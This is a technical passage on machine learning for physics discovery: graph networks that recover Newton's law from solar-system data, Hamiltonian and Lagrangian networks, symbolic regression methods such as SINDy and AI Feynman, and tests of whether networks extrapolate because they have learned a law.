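For each pair of bodies, a small network receives the displacement between them and one adjustable number per body, and outputs a force. The rest of the design is fixed:

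1. The force on a body is the sum of the forces from all the others.
2. The body's acceleration is that sum divided by its adjustable number. This is Newton's second law, and it gives the number the role of a mass.
3. The network computes one force per pair and reverses it for the other body, which is Newton's third law.
4. The force depends on relative positions, so the law is the same everywhere in space.

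Lemos and colleagues also rotated the whole solar system at random at every training step. This encourages the network to treat all directions alike but doesn't force it to.

The masses were not supplied. Training adjusted them together with the weights of the force network, except for the sun's mass, which stayed at 1 because the data can't determine the overall scale. The masses can be learned because the architecture includes Newton's third law. For example, the moon accelerates toward Earth about 81 times as strongly as Earth accelerates toward the moon, so if the two forces are equal, Earth must have about 81 times the moon's mass. Without the third law, the learned values could be arbitrary, because the force network could multiply by a body's value and cancel the division in step 2.

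The trained network's squared relative error in acceleration was about 0.2%, or a typical error of 4% or 5%. Its predicted orbits diverged from the true ones after several months. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average.

Next, Lemos and colleagues ran symbolic regression on 500 outputs of the force network. The search could use addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and it tested more than a hundred million formulas. The highest-scoring one was

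$$\mathbf{F} = -G\,\frac{M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf{r}$$

which is Newton's law, with a value of $G$ close to the true one. They then put this formula in place of the force network and fitted the masses again. The average error fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The formula had beaten the network's forecasts even before the masses were refitted, which suggests that the search for a short formula removed some of the network's errors.

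The mass errors may be larger than the percentages suggest, because the network and the plots use logarithms of mass and the paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages do too. For a moon with a hundred-billionth of the sun's mass, an error of 1.6% in the logarithm would be a factor of 1.5 in the mass. Errors that large are plausible because a body's mass shows up only in the motion of its neighbors, so the data hardly determine some of the masses. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and Saturn's moon Hyperion is too light to disturb anything much. As expected, the bodies with the least influence on others had the worst mass estimates.

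### A pendulum in Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks

Another way to build in physics is to have the network learn an energy function and derive the motion from it. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) did this with Hamilton's equations, which Cranmer and colleagues later used in one of their graph networks.

Take a frictionless pendulum with mass, length and gravity all equal to 1. Its angle is $q$, its momentum is $p$, and its energy is

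$$H = \tfrac12p^2 + 1 - \cos q$$

An ordinary network takes $q$ and $p$ and outputs their rates of change. A Hamiltonian network outputs a single number, its estimate of $H$. The program calculates the rates by putting the slopes of this estimate into Hamilton's equations, and training compares them with the observed rates. At $q=1$ and $p=0.5$, the correct $H$ gives rates of $0.5$ and $-\sin 1\approx-0.841$.

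These equations conserve the learned energy whatever function the network has learned:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

An ordinary network has no such protection. If it outputs $-0.83$ instead of $-0.841$ for the second rate, the pendulum gains energy at a rate of about $0.006$. Such errors can build up over many swings.

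A Lagrangian network learns a different function of the angle and the velocity $v$. For the pendulum, the Lagrangian is kinetic minus potential energy, $L=\frac12v^2-(1-\cos q)$. The acceleration follows from a formula that *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives for any number of coordinates. For one coordinate it is

$$a = \frac{\partial L/\partial q - v\,\partial^2L/\partial q\,\partial v}{\partial^2L/\partial v^2}$$

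For the pendulum this gives $a=-\sin q$, the same motion as before.

A Lagrangian network has the advantage that researchers don't need to know the momentum. For a single pendulum, the momentum is mass times velocity in these units, but for a double pendulum, each momentum is a complicated function of the angles and velocities. In *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates* (2020), a Hamiltonian network received the double pendulum's velocities instead of its momenta and failed badly. A network that must fit an energy function in the wrong coordinates can do worse than an ordinary network. *Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2020) reports good energy conservation on the double pendulum without using the momenta.

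A Lagrangian network can predict perfectly and still learn a function that looks different from the known Lagrangian. Adding $c\,q\,v$ to $L$, for any constant $c$, doesn't change the acceleration because the extra terms cancel. The data therefore don't determine a unique Lagrangian, much as they didn't determine a unique message in a graph network.

Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, compared a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one, using equal data, nearly equal network sizes and the same method for stepping forward in time. After about 16 pendulum swings, the Hamiltonian network's largest energy error was 42 times smaller than the ordinary network's. After about one and a half Kepler orbits, it was 8 times smaller. But when the whole experiment used only eight pendulum trajectories, the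 ordinary network had half the Hamiltonian network's error, so a correct assumption doesn't always help when data are scarce.

### Which assumption produces the benefit

A Hamiltonian network has several assumptions built into it, which Gruver, Finzi and colleagues tested separately in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022). They used pendulums with several links, or with springs for links, and made forecasts 20 times as long as the training sequences.

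The first test was of energy conservation. The Hamiltonian networks forecast better, but among networks with similar forecast errors, the Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better than ordinary ones. A Hamiltonian network exactly conserves its own learned energy function. Training matches only the slopes of this function to the data, and small errors in slope can add up to a large difference from the true energy.

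Penalizing an ordinary network for violating the mathematical condition that makes motion Hamiltonian did not consistently improve its forecasts, even when the network nearly satisfied the condition.

The assumption that mattered most was second-order dynamics. Gruver and colleagues built into an ordinary network the rule that position changes at the rate given by the velocity, so the network had to learn only the acceleration, which is $-\sin q$ for the pendulum above. This closed most of the gap to the Hamiltonian networks. A gap remained for pendulums described by joint angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the formulas for the accelerations, but it disappeared for spring pendulums in ordinary $x$ and $y$ coordinates.

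The results of Kemunto and colleagues seem to conflict with this, because their Hamiltonian network's energy error leveled off early while the ordinary network's kept growing. The difference is probably due to the systems tested. A single pendulum repeats the same small loop of states, and over that region their learned energy was never off by more than about 0.0002. The multi-link pendulums pass through many more states. Kemunto and colleagues also compared their network only with one that had to learn both rates, so second-order dynamics could account for part of the factor of 42. Testing a third network that learned only the acceleration would have shown how much.

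### What each system assumed and what it found

| System | Assumed | Found |
|---|---|---|
| SciNet (Iten and colleagues) | Two numbers, each with a fixed weekly step | Sun-centered angles, in combination, and their weekly steps |
| Graph networks on simulated particles (Cranmer and colleagues) | Pairwise messages that add, kept small | Several force laws, up to a linear transformation |
| Solar-system network (Lemos and colleagues) | Pairwise forces that add, Newton's second and third laws, the same law everywhere | Attraction, its inverse-square form, the product of the masses, relative masses |
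| Hamiltonian network (Greydanus and colleagues) | A conserved energy, correct momenta | The shape of the energy function |
| Lagrangian network | Motion that follows from a Lagrangian | One of many valid Lagrangians |
| Second-order network (Gruver and colleagues) | Position changes at the rate given by the velocity | The acceleration |

The networks' designers built in everything in the middle column. Lemos and colleagues' network, for example, would have added up pairwise forces even if gravity didn't work that way, so its success is only indirect evidence that gravity does.

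The objection is wrong about the inverse-square form, which came from the data rather than the architecture. The force network could have expressed a pull that grows with distance or falls as $1/r^3$, but neither fit the data. When Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks with much the same structure on springs, the networks recovered spring forces.

The product of the masses in the force law came partly from the data and partly from Newton's third law. The planets' motions show that a body's acceleration toward its neighbor depends on the neighbor and the distance but not on the body itself. Let $s_2/r^2$ be the acceleration of body 1 toward body 2, and $s_1/r^2$ the acceleration of body 2 toward body 1. The third law requires $m_1s_2=m_2s_1$, so $s/m$ must be the same for every body. If this ratio is $G$, the force is $Gm_1m_2/r^2$.

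Lemos and colleagues also gave the network some help that is easy to overlook. It received the logarithms of distance and mass, and the size of its output was the exponential of a number it computed. In these terms, Newton's law is a straight line:

$$\log F = \log G + \log m_1 + \log m_2 - 2\log r$$

On logarithmic axes, a $1/r^3$ law is also a straight line, with a slope of $-3$, so using logarithms didn't supply the exponent. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that it did make learning easier, because power laws become simple to fit, and someone who didn't know the answer might not have chosen it.

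### Assumptions in ordinary science

Lemos and colleagues argue that nobody can discover a theory without assumptions, and that even an equation of motion requires the concepts of space and time. Newton used his third law to argue that gravity depends on both masses. Physicists routinely assume that a law is the same in every place and direction, and they would find few laws if they had to consider every possible function of every variable.

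Iten and colleagues, by contrast, want a system that works on any physical data without adaptation. They mention pairwise interaction as an assumption to avoid because it may not hold everywhere. They concede that their general method doesn't yet perform as well as methods adapted to a particular kind of system.

Lemos and colleagues have the stronger case when the goal is to extract an unknown law, since SciNet found useful coordinates but no force. But a network can't drop an assumption built into its architecture when the data contradict it, as a physicist can, so researchers have to test those assumptions. For example, they can train a second network without one of them and check whether it predicts new data better.

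### Friction and three-body forces

A network's forecasts can be wrong when its architecture builds in a law that the system doesn't obey. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Hamiltonian network on measurements of a real pendulum, which slowly lost energy to friction. The network's forecasts still roughly conserved energy. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation, since the design assumes that a conserved quantity exists.

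Rayamajhi and Singal (2026), in *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System*, studied a simulated mass on a spring with weak damping. Its energy halves about every 35 seconds, or five and a half swings, so a forecast that conserves energy would soon be badly wrong. The usual Lagrangian can't describe this motion, but one that changes with time can:

$$L = e^{bt/m}\left(\tfrac12mv^2-\tfrac12kq^2\right)$$

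where $b$ is the strength of the damping and $k$ the stiffness of the spring. Rayamajhi and Singal gave one Lagrangian network the time as an extra input, and it predicted the damped motion. A second network without the time also succeeded, but only because they had written the value of $b/m$ into its training error. The first network had to find the damping in the data, while the second received it from the researchers. Someone who saw only the two sets of accurate forecasts would miss this difference.

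Gruver and colleagues found the same weakness in more complicated systems. On damped pendulums, a plain Hamiltonian network fitted the data poorly. An ordinary network with second-order dynamics did about as well as a Hamiltonian network with an added friction term, and used a fraction of the parameters. Simulated walking robots don't conserve energy either, because their motors add it and their feet hit the ground. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary networks on every robot tested, and the second-order networks, whose weaker assumption still held, did best.

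Researchers continue to develop energy-conserving networks despite this limit. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (2026) improves long forecasts by splitting the energy into local parts, but states that its current design does not handle friction or outside forces.

A false assumption about pairwise forces could be harder to notice. Suppose two bodies attract each other with a force of $1/r^2$, but a third body nearby weakens the pull by 10%. A network that can only add pairwise forces, trained on groups of three that always stay close together, could learn $0.9/r^2$ and predict those groups perfectly. Symbolic regression would return a simple formula with the wrong constant. The mistake would appear only in tests on two bodies alone, where the network's force would be 10% too weak.

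## Symbolic regression through a network and directly on data

Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network on simulated particles and then searched for formulas that fit its messages. They could also have run the formula search on the simulated accelerations, without a network. Training a network takes extra work and introduces the network's own errors, so it has to bring some benefit in return. It might do so in four ways:

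- It splits one long formula into short parts, which a search can find separately.
- It supplies values that nobody observed. For example, the data contain each particle's total acceleration but not the force from any single neighbor.
- It smooths out noise.
- Researchers can query it at new points, which gives the search more data than the experiment did.

### Counting candidate formulas

Under gravity with $G=1$, a neighbor of mass $m_2$ gives a particle an acceleration of $m_2\Delta x/r^3$ in the $x$ direction. Written with only the four basic operations, this formula has five slots for variables, which hold $m_2$, $\Delta x$, and $r$ three times. If the search can choose from $m_1$, $m_2$, $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $r$, the number of formulas with five slots is

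$$14\times4^4\times5^5\approx1.1\times10^7$$

A formula with four operations has five slots to fill. There are 14 ways to place the brackets, four choices for each operation and five choices for each slot, which gives about 11 million formulas. Many of these are the same formula written differently, and a computer can test them all.

In a four-particle simulation, the observed acceleration is the sum of three such terms. The formula has 15 slots, and the search can choose from 13 variables (the particle's own mass and four numbers for each neighbor). The count rises to about $4\times10^{31}$. With 100 particles, it has nearly 1,900 digits.

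Cranmer and colleagues make a similar argument about formulas with two unknown parts, $f\big(\sum_j g(\mathbf{x}_j)\big)$. If each part has a billion candidates, a joint search has $10^{18}$ possible combinations. Fitting the two parts of a trained network separately reduces this to two billion candidates. These counts overstate the difference, because a genetic search builds on partial successes instead of trying every combination.

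### What the researchers tested

Tan and colleagues say that a graph network is essential for this problem because symbolic regression on the raw data "fails to recover the true interaction forces". They give the example of a system with 100 particles. They support the claim only with the counting argument. Their simulations had four particles, and they don't report trying symbolic regression directly on the data from any of these simulations.

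Cranmer and colleagues did run a direct search. They gave Eureqa the features of every particle in a six-body system with a $1/r^2$ force, and it searched for a formula for one particle's acceleration. All the formulas fitted badly. The one they print, for particle 2, is

$$\ddot{x}_2 = \frac{0.426}{367y_4-1470}+\frac{2.88\times10^5\,x_1}{2.08\times10^3\,y_4+446\,y_4^2}-5.98\times10^{-5}x_6-109\,x_1$$

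This formula contains no masses. It also doesn't contain the position of particle 2, so it can't depend on the distance from that particle to any other.

Symbolic regression failed in the experiment when it was run directly on the data, but distillation through the network had several advantages at once. It used displacements and distances, while the formula printed for the direct search uses raw coordinates, and it had to describe one pair of particles instead of a sum over five. The comparison therefore can't show whether the network itself made the difference.

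### Three direct methods

Eureqa grew out of work by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson (2009), who searched motion-tracking data from oscillators and pendulums for physical laws. As *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) describes it, their program evolved expressions that stay constant as the system moves. Such a search needs protection against trivial answers like the number 5, which also stays constant. The program therefore scored candidates on how well they predicted the way the measured variables change relative to each other. If $f(\theta,\omega)$ is constant as a pendulum swings, then

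$$\frac{d\omega}{d\theta} = -\frac{\partial f/\partial\theta}{\partial f/\partial\omega}$$

At an angle of 1 and an angular velocity of 0.5, the pendulum from the earlier sections has an acceleration of $-0.841$, so the measured ratio is $-0.841/0.5\approx-1.68$. The energy $\frac12\omega^2-\cos\theta$ also gives $-1.68$. The candidate $\theta^2+\omega^2$ gives $-2$, so it scores worse. The constant 5 gives 0/0.

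The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) says that this method found laws "without prior knowledge of physics, kinematics, or geometry". Hillar and Sommer (2012) had already disputed this claim in their *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, which *Science* had rejected. They argue that the score encodes a consequence of Hamilton's equations. For the pendulum, dividing one of Hamilton's equations by the other does give the condition above, with the energy as $f$. They also suggest that Schmidt and Lipson may have used a different score from the one they described.

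The condition holds for any constant quantity, so it doesn't require all of mechanics. But a researcher who looks for a constant function of the angle and velocity has already assumed that one exists, much like someone who builds a Hamiltonian network. Hillar and Sommer are right that a direct search can also contain physical assumptions.

SINDy, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016, turns the search into a regression:

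1. The researcher lists candidate terms, such as $\theta$, $\omega$, $\theta^2$, $\theta\omega$ and $\sin\theta$.
2. The program estimates the rate of change of each variable from the data.
3. It fits each rate as a weighted sum of the candidate terms, removes terms with small weights, and fits again.

For the pendulum's acceleration, only $\sin\theta$ should remain, with a weight of $-1$. SINDy is fast, but it can only return a weighted sum of terms on the list. If the list contained powers of $\theta$ but not $\sin\theta$, it would return something like $-\theta+\theta^3/6$, which is accurate only for small swings.

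AI Feynman, by Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), uses a network to simplify the problem before the search. It trains the network on the data and evaluates it at new points to look for symmetries. For example, if moving two bodies by the same amount leaves the network's output unchanged, the program can replace their two positions with the difference and search for a formula in fewer variables. In a test on 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures, it found all of them, while Eureqa found 71. One was the law of gravity with nine input variables, but the data for it included the force between a single pair of bodies, which the particle simulations leave out. Cranmer and colleagues also note that AI Feynman couldn't fit the constants that their particle problems required.

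### Giving the direct search the same sum

A researcher can build into a direct search the assumption that the forces from different neighbors add. The program then looks for one function $g$, evaluates each candidate for every neighbor, adds the results, and compares the total with the observed acceleration. For four particles, this cuts the number of candidates from $4\times10^{31}$ to 11 million, the same as for a single pair. Each candidate takes about three times as long to test as it would for a single pair, or 99 times as long with 100 particles, but this increase is tiny compared with the reduction in candidates.

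For example, suppose a particle at the origin has two neighbors. One has mass 2 and stays at $(3,4)$. The other has mass 1 and moves from $(-1,0)$ in the first snapshot to $(-2,0)$ in the second. A SINDy-style regression could use two candidate terms, each already summed over the neighbors: $\sum_j m_j\Delta x_j/r_j^2$ for a $1/r$ force and $\sum_j m_j\Delta x_j/r_j^3$ for a $1/r^2$ force.

| Snapshot | Observed acceleration | $1/r$ term | $1/r^2$ term |
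|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.952 | −0.760 | −0.952 |
| 2 | −0.202 | −0.260 | −0.202 |

The only weights that fit both snapshots are 0 for the first term and 1 for the second. The regression finds the right law without a network or measurements of the force from either neighbor.

The direct search also has an easier target. Each message in a graph network mixes the $x$ and $y$ components of the force, so the distilled inverse-square formula needed both and had a complexity of 20. A formula for the observed $x$-acceleration needs only $\Delta x$ and has a complexity of 12 on the same scale.

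For these simulated particles, the huge saving in the counting argument comes from assuming that pair forces add, and a direct search can make the same assumption. Neither Cranmer and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report a direct search that does this, so their experiments don't measure how much advantage the network would still have.

The network probably keeps a real advantage when the calculation after the sum is also unknown. The dark matter experiment by Cranmer and colleagues is the best example. They predicted how dense the surroundings of a clump of dark matter are from the clump's own mass $M_i$ and the masses $M_j$ and distances $r_{ij}$ of its neighbors, of which it had 71 on average. The distilled formula was

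$$\hat\delta_i = C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i} \qquad\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where the $C$s are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. A direct search would have had to find the sum and the fraction on the left together. But the result is less exotic than it looks. The fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, so a neighbor's contribution falls off extremely steeply beyond a certain distance. The sum is therefore close to a total over all neighbors within a fixed radius, which is what the hand-designed formula also used.

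A network also helps when the data leave out properties of the bodies. Lemos and colleagues' network learned 30 masses together with the force. A direct search would have to refit those masses for every candidate formula.

### Noisy and sparse data

Direct methods often need rates of change, and estimating these from measurements magnifies noise, as with the double pendulum's velocity earlier. This problem didn't arise with the simulated particles, because the simulator supplied exact accelerations.

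Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested a network as a remedy in *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data*. They studied quantities that vary over space and time, such as the height of a wave, on a coarse 32-by-32 grid. Their graph network passes messages between neighboring grid points, and PySR then searches for formulas that fit the messages and the value at each point. They compared it with PDE-Net 2.0, another neural method, which estimates slopes from neighboring grid points. The table gives the mean squared error against the noise-free values.

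| System | Noise | PDE-Net 2.0 | Symbolic graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.00025 |
| Wave | 0.1% | 0.00003 | 0.00054 |
| Wave | 0.2% | failed | 0.00000000014 |
| Wave | 10% | not run | 0.078 |
| Drifting, spreading packet | 0% | 0.054 | 0.0056 |
| Drifting, spreading packet | 1% | 38,400 | 0.0031 |
| Drifting, spreading packet | 10% | not run | 0.014 |

The symbolic graph network handled noise much better than PDE-Net, although PDE-Net was more accurate on the nearly clean wave. The wave errors are erratic. The error with 0.2% noise is almost two million times smaller than the error with no noise, which suggests that the result depends heavily on luck in the formula search. At 10% noise, the error is 0.078, not much better than the roughly 0.125 from a formula that always predicts zero.

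The best wave formula was $u=\sin(3.1416x)\sin(3.1416y)\cos(3.1416t)$. It describes this particular wave almost perfectly, but it isn't the wave equation and would be useless for a wave with a different shape. Chen and colleagues criticize PDE-Net for also missing the wave equation. In PDE-Net's equation, each point's acceleration is proportional to its height, whereas in the true law it depends on how the wave curves around that point. But in this wave the curvature is proportional to the height everywhere, so both laws fit the data equally well, and no method could have identified the right one.

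The fluid test has a similar limitation. The data came from a vortex that keeps its shape while its speeds shrink to 0.99005 of their value at each step. With 0.1% noise, the network's formula multiplied the horizontal velocity by about 0.99006, with a small correction. That is an accurate decay rate for this vortex, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how fluids flow in general. Chen and colleagues didn't compare this result with any other method.

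Their study didn't include a direct search, so it can't show whether the network was better than one. The best wave formula uses only the coordinates $x$, $y$ and $t$, which PySR received as inputs, and none of the messages. PySR might have found it from the coordinates and measured heights alone. They also smoothed the measurements first with a standard filter that fits low-degree polynomials to neighboring points, and a direct search could use the same filter. Some direct methods avoid computing slopes by working with averages over small regions, though Chen and colleagues say that these methods need densely spaced data.

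When data are sparse, a network can fill in missing points, but their accuracy depends on the assumptions built into its training. Tan and colleagues trained a network to fit ten temperature readings from a simulated cooling rod and to satisfy the heat equation, with only the rate of heat flow left to find. They then sampled 5,000 values from the network and ran PySR on them. The result was $\sin(3.144x)\,e^{-1.981t}$, very close to the true $\sin(\pi x)\,e^{-1.974t}$. The sampled values were accurate because the training already included the law, which would be unknown in a real search.

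### When a distilled formula is wrong

Symbolic regression directly on data searches for the law of the system, while distillation searches for the function that a network computes. If the network hasn't learned the law, a correct distillation returns a different formula. This makes the strange force formulas from the orbit transformer hard to interpret, because they may describe what the network computed or come from a failed search.

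The two aims can get mixed up. Refitting a distilled formula's constants to the original data, as Cranmer and colleagues do, usually makes the formula describe the system better but the network less exactly.

When the law is known, a researcher can compare the formula with both the network's outputs and the law, using inputs that the search didn't see:

| Formula fits the network | Formula fits the law | Likely explanation |
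|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network computes something close to the law |
| Yes | No | The network learned something else, and the formula reports it faithfully |
| No | No | The search failed, and the network may or may not have learned the law |
| No | Yes | The search removed errors that the network makes |

The formula from Lemos and colleagues' solar-system network probably belongs in the last row, since it predicted the orbits better than the network did.

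If the formula doesn't fit the law, several checks can help to locate the problem:

- **Score the true law.** Fit its constants to the network's outputs. If it fits them better than the distilled formula and is no more complicated, the search missed it. If it fits them clearly worse, the network is computing something else.
- **Run the search on a known answer.** Generate outputs from the true law, add errors as large as the network's, and keep the same settings. If the search can't recover the law here, its failure on the network means little. Vafa and colleagues' oracle check was a test of this kind.
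- **Repeat the search, then the training.** If different searches on the same outputs return different formulas, the search is unreliable or the function has no short formula. If the formula changes only when the researcher retrains the network, the networks have learned different functions.
- **Look at what is left over.** Subtract the formula from the network's outputs. If the remainder changes smoothly with distance, for example, the formula has missed something. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which applies distillation to materials and chemistry, keeps the predictive information that the formula can't easily express.

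Tan and colleagues provide a good case for these checks. They simulated the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic:

$$\dot z_1=10(z_2-z_1) \qquad \dot z_2=z_1(28-z_3)-z_2 \qquad \dot z_3=z_1z_2-2.7z_3$$

Tan and colleagues mixed the three variables of the Lorenz system into ten observed channels, each a different weighted sum. A network compressed the channels back to three numbers and learned how those change. The distilled equations differ from Lorenz's. They attribute the difference to the coordinates the network learned and to its imperfect predictions.

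The choice of coordinates can't be the whole explanation. The network's three numbers are weighted sums of the channels plus constants, and such a change of coordinates can't turn a product of two variables into a product of three. Two of the three distilled equations contain products of three variables, which must come from the network's errors or from the search. Refitting the equations to the network's outputs without those terms would show which. If the fit gets clearly worse, the terms describe something the network computes.

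A direct method could compete with the network on this example. The channels are exact weighted sums of three variables, so standard linear algebra can reduce them to three coordinates. In those coordinates, each rate of change is a weighted sum of ten terms: a constant, the three variables, and their six squares and products. The simulated data had no noise and included the exact rates of change, so an ordinary regression could find all the weights. Like the network's equations, the resulting equations would look unfamiliar until someone found coordinates that made them simple. SINDy has a neural version for this kind of problem, and Tan and colleagues based their experiment on one of its benchmarks. They compare the designs of the two methods but not their accuracy.

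## Extrapolation as evidence of a learned law

Researchers can also test a formula, or the network it came from, on conditions that the training data didn't cover. Anyone who treats success there as evidence of a law relies on an argument like this one:

1. A law holds everywhere.
2. Interpolation, which fills in values between known examples, is reliable only near those examples.
3. The network predicts accurately far from its training data.
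4. Therefore the network isn't interpolating, and it has probably learned the law.

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) also relies on the converse, that a model that has learned the true law should make reasonable predictions under any circumstances. Both the original claim and its converse have exceptions.

### Extrapolating without the law

A symmetry built into a network can let it predict accurately far outside its training data. Doubling every position in an orbit while keeping the same time step gives a correct orbit around a star eight times as heavy. A network that divides all positions by the planet's starting distance, predicts the next position, and multiplies the result by that distance will therefore handle the doubled orbit exactly as well as the original, even if its predictor is only a table of stored orbits.

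A network can also extrapolate well by luck, because the kind of function it computes happens to match the law. Cranmer and colleagues point out that many common networks continue in a straight line outside their training data. Suppose such a network has learned the force $1/r^2$ accurately between distances 1 and 2. At distance 2 the force is 0.25, and it is falling by 0.25 per unit of distance. The straight line therefore reaches zero at distance 3, where the true force is 0.11, and beyond that the network predicts a push instead of a pull.

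If the network instead works with the logarithms of force and distance, as the solar-system network of Lemos and colleagues did, the law is a straight line and the network can extrapolate it perfectly. But it would also extend a straight line for a force that vanishes beyond distance 3, and its predictions past that distance would be wrong.

### Failing with the law

A program that contains the exact law can still get a long forecast wrong. When the simple Newtonian predictor starts from two exact positions on a circular orbit of radius 1, with $GM=1$ and a time step of 0.2, its planet circles about 0.7% too fast. After about 75 orbits, the predicted planet is on the opposite side of the sun from the real one.

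A network that has learned a law can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues has no token for a coordinate beyond 50 astronomical units, so it can't place a planet at 60. The taxi detours raised a similar problem, because a network with a good map can still lose track of its position.

### Five kinds of shift

How much a success or failure counts as evidence depends on how the test conditions differ from training. The table shows how the two orbit predictors would perform under five kinds of change.

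| Shift | Orbit example | Keplerian predictor | Newtonian predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parameter values | A star heavier than any in training | Works | Works if it gets the new $GM$ |
| New combinations | A heavy star with a very elongated orbit, when training had each only separately | Works | Works if it gets $GM$ and the time step is short |
| More bodies | A second star | Fails | Works if it adds the second pull |
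| Longer times | Thousands of steps after training on a hundred | Works | Slowly drifts |
| Changed law | A pull that falls as $1/r^3$ | Fails | Fails |

The Keplerian predictor passes three of the five tests without a law of force. Accurate extrapolation is therefore evidence that a network has some rule that extends beyond its data, but that rule may be one like Kepler's laws rather than a law of force. Of these tests, adding bodies best distinguishes the two predictors.

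The last row is different because a predictor with Newton's law built in should fail there. A network that still predicted well after the law changed would have to be inferring the force from the recent path.

### More bodies than in training

In a 2019 study, Cranmer and colleagues tested graph networks on systems with more bodies than the networks had trained on. They simulated gravity in three dimensions, trained some networks on four bodies and others on six, and varied the number of components in each message. Then they measured the error on systems with other numbers of bodies.

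When a network's messages had more than three components, its error grew rapidly as bodies were added. Networks whose messages had two or three components did better. The researchers suggest that the networks with more components calculated part of the force after summing the messages, which works only for a fixed number of bodies.

This supports the link between a pairwise force and generalization, but the networks with two-component messages complicate it. A force in three dimensions has three components, so a two-component message can hardly carry all of it, and these networks must have been missing part of the force. Their error still stayed more stable as bodies were added than that of networks with wide messages, so a stable error does not prove that a network has learned the complete force law.

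A network can also fail this test even when its messages contain the right force. As the section on force laws explained, a network trained only on four-particle systems can add a constant $\mathbf{b}$ to every message and subtract $3\mathbf{b}$ from the total. With eight particles, each particle receives seven messages, so an unwanted $4\mathbf{b}$ remains. Symbolic regression on the messages would still return the correct force plus a constant. Training on systems of several sizes would prevent this, because no single correction works for every size.

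### A formula and its network on dark matter

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues compared a graph network with a formula extracted from it on data that neither had been fitted to. The task, in their dark matter simulation, was to predict how much denser than average a clump's surroundings are. They held out the 20% of clumps in the densest surroundings, trained the network on the other 80%, and extracted a formula from it. The formula had the same form as the one they had found with all the data, and they fitted its constants to the same 80%.

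| | Average error on the training clumps | Average error on the densest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was 28% worse than the network on the training data and 37% better on other data. The network had probably fitted details of the training clumps that didn't hold for other data, and the search for a short formula discarded them.

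Nobody knows an exact law for this problem, so the result can't show that the formula is an exact law. Its success also has a simpler explanation. The density around a clump is roughly the nearby mass divided by the volume, and the formula is linear in a sum that mostly counts nearby mass, so extending it to denser surroundings is almost guaranteed to be about right. A formula with a less suitable mathematical form could have failed badly.

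The errors are also slightly inconsistent. The formula's two errors average about 0.083, weighted by the number of clumps. Fitting the same form to all the clumps should give an error no higher than that, but the researchers got 0.088. Perhaps the search for the best constants stopped early, or the errors come from different sets of clumps. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between 0.142 and 0.089.

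### Video models and the nearest training case

Kang and colleagues tested extrapolation in models that generate video. They simulated three scenes: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. For each scene, they trained diffusion models with 22 to 310 million weights from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out the velocities, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' velocities in the generated video.

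Within the training range, the models were nearly perfect. For constant motion, the largest of these models, trained on the most data, had a velocity error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 from the measurement alone. For speeds and sizes outside the range, its error was 0.427. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 there as its training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos.

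Results were much better for new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and balls. Everything that could move fell and collided. Of the 70 possible sets of objects, the researchers kept ten for testing. People judged whether each generated video broke the laws of physics.

| Sets of objects in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar sets | Implausible, new sets |
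|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the amount of data, but the table can't establish this because the number of videos rose tenfold along with the number of sets.

Several further experiments suggest that the models were copying the nearest training case:

- **A gap in the speeds.** When training included only very slow and very fast balls, a ball that started at medium speed tended to speed up or slow down toward one of the two groups. With a narrower gap, the models mostly got it right.
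- **Collisions.** The models handled missing combinations of speeds well if training data surrounded them on all sides, and badly if the combinations lay outside the training region.
- **Reversed videos.** A model trained on fast balls moving right made slow balls too fast. When the training set also contained mirror images, a slow ball sometimes turned around and moved left.
- **Color and shape.** After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square. A red square became a ball. There were no exceptions in 1,400 tests.

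The failures with speed are striking because the rules are simple. To continue constant motion, a program only has to repeat the last displacement. For two balls of given masses, the velocities after the collision are weighted sums of the velocities before it, so even a linear fit would extrapolate correctly.

The experiment with color and shape is weaker evidence about mechanics, because failing to keep an object's shape constant is different from using the wrong law of motion. Kang and colleagues also judged the models only by their videos. A model might represent a slow ball's speed correctly and still generate a fast one, because it had learned to generate only videos with fast balls.

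### Pretrained models and a shaken pendulum

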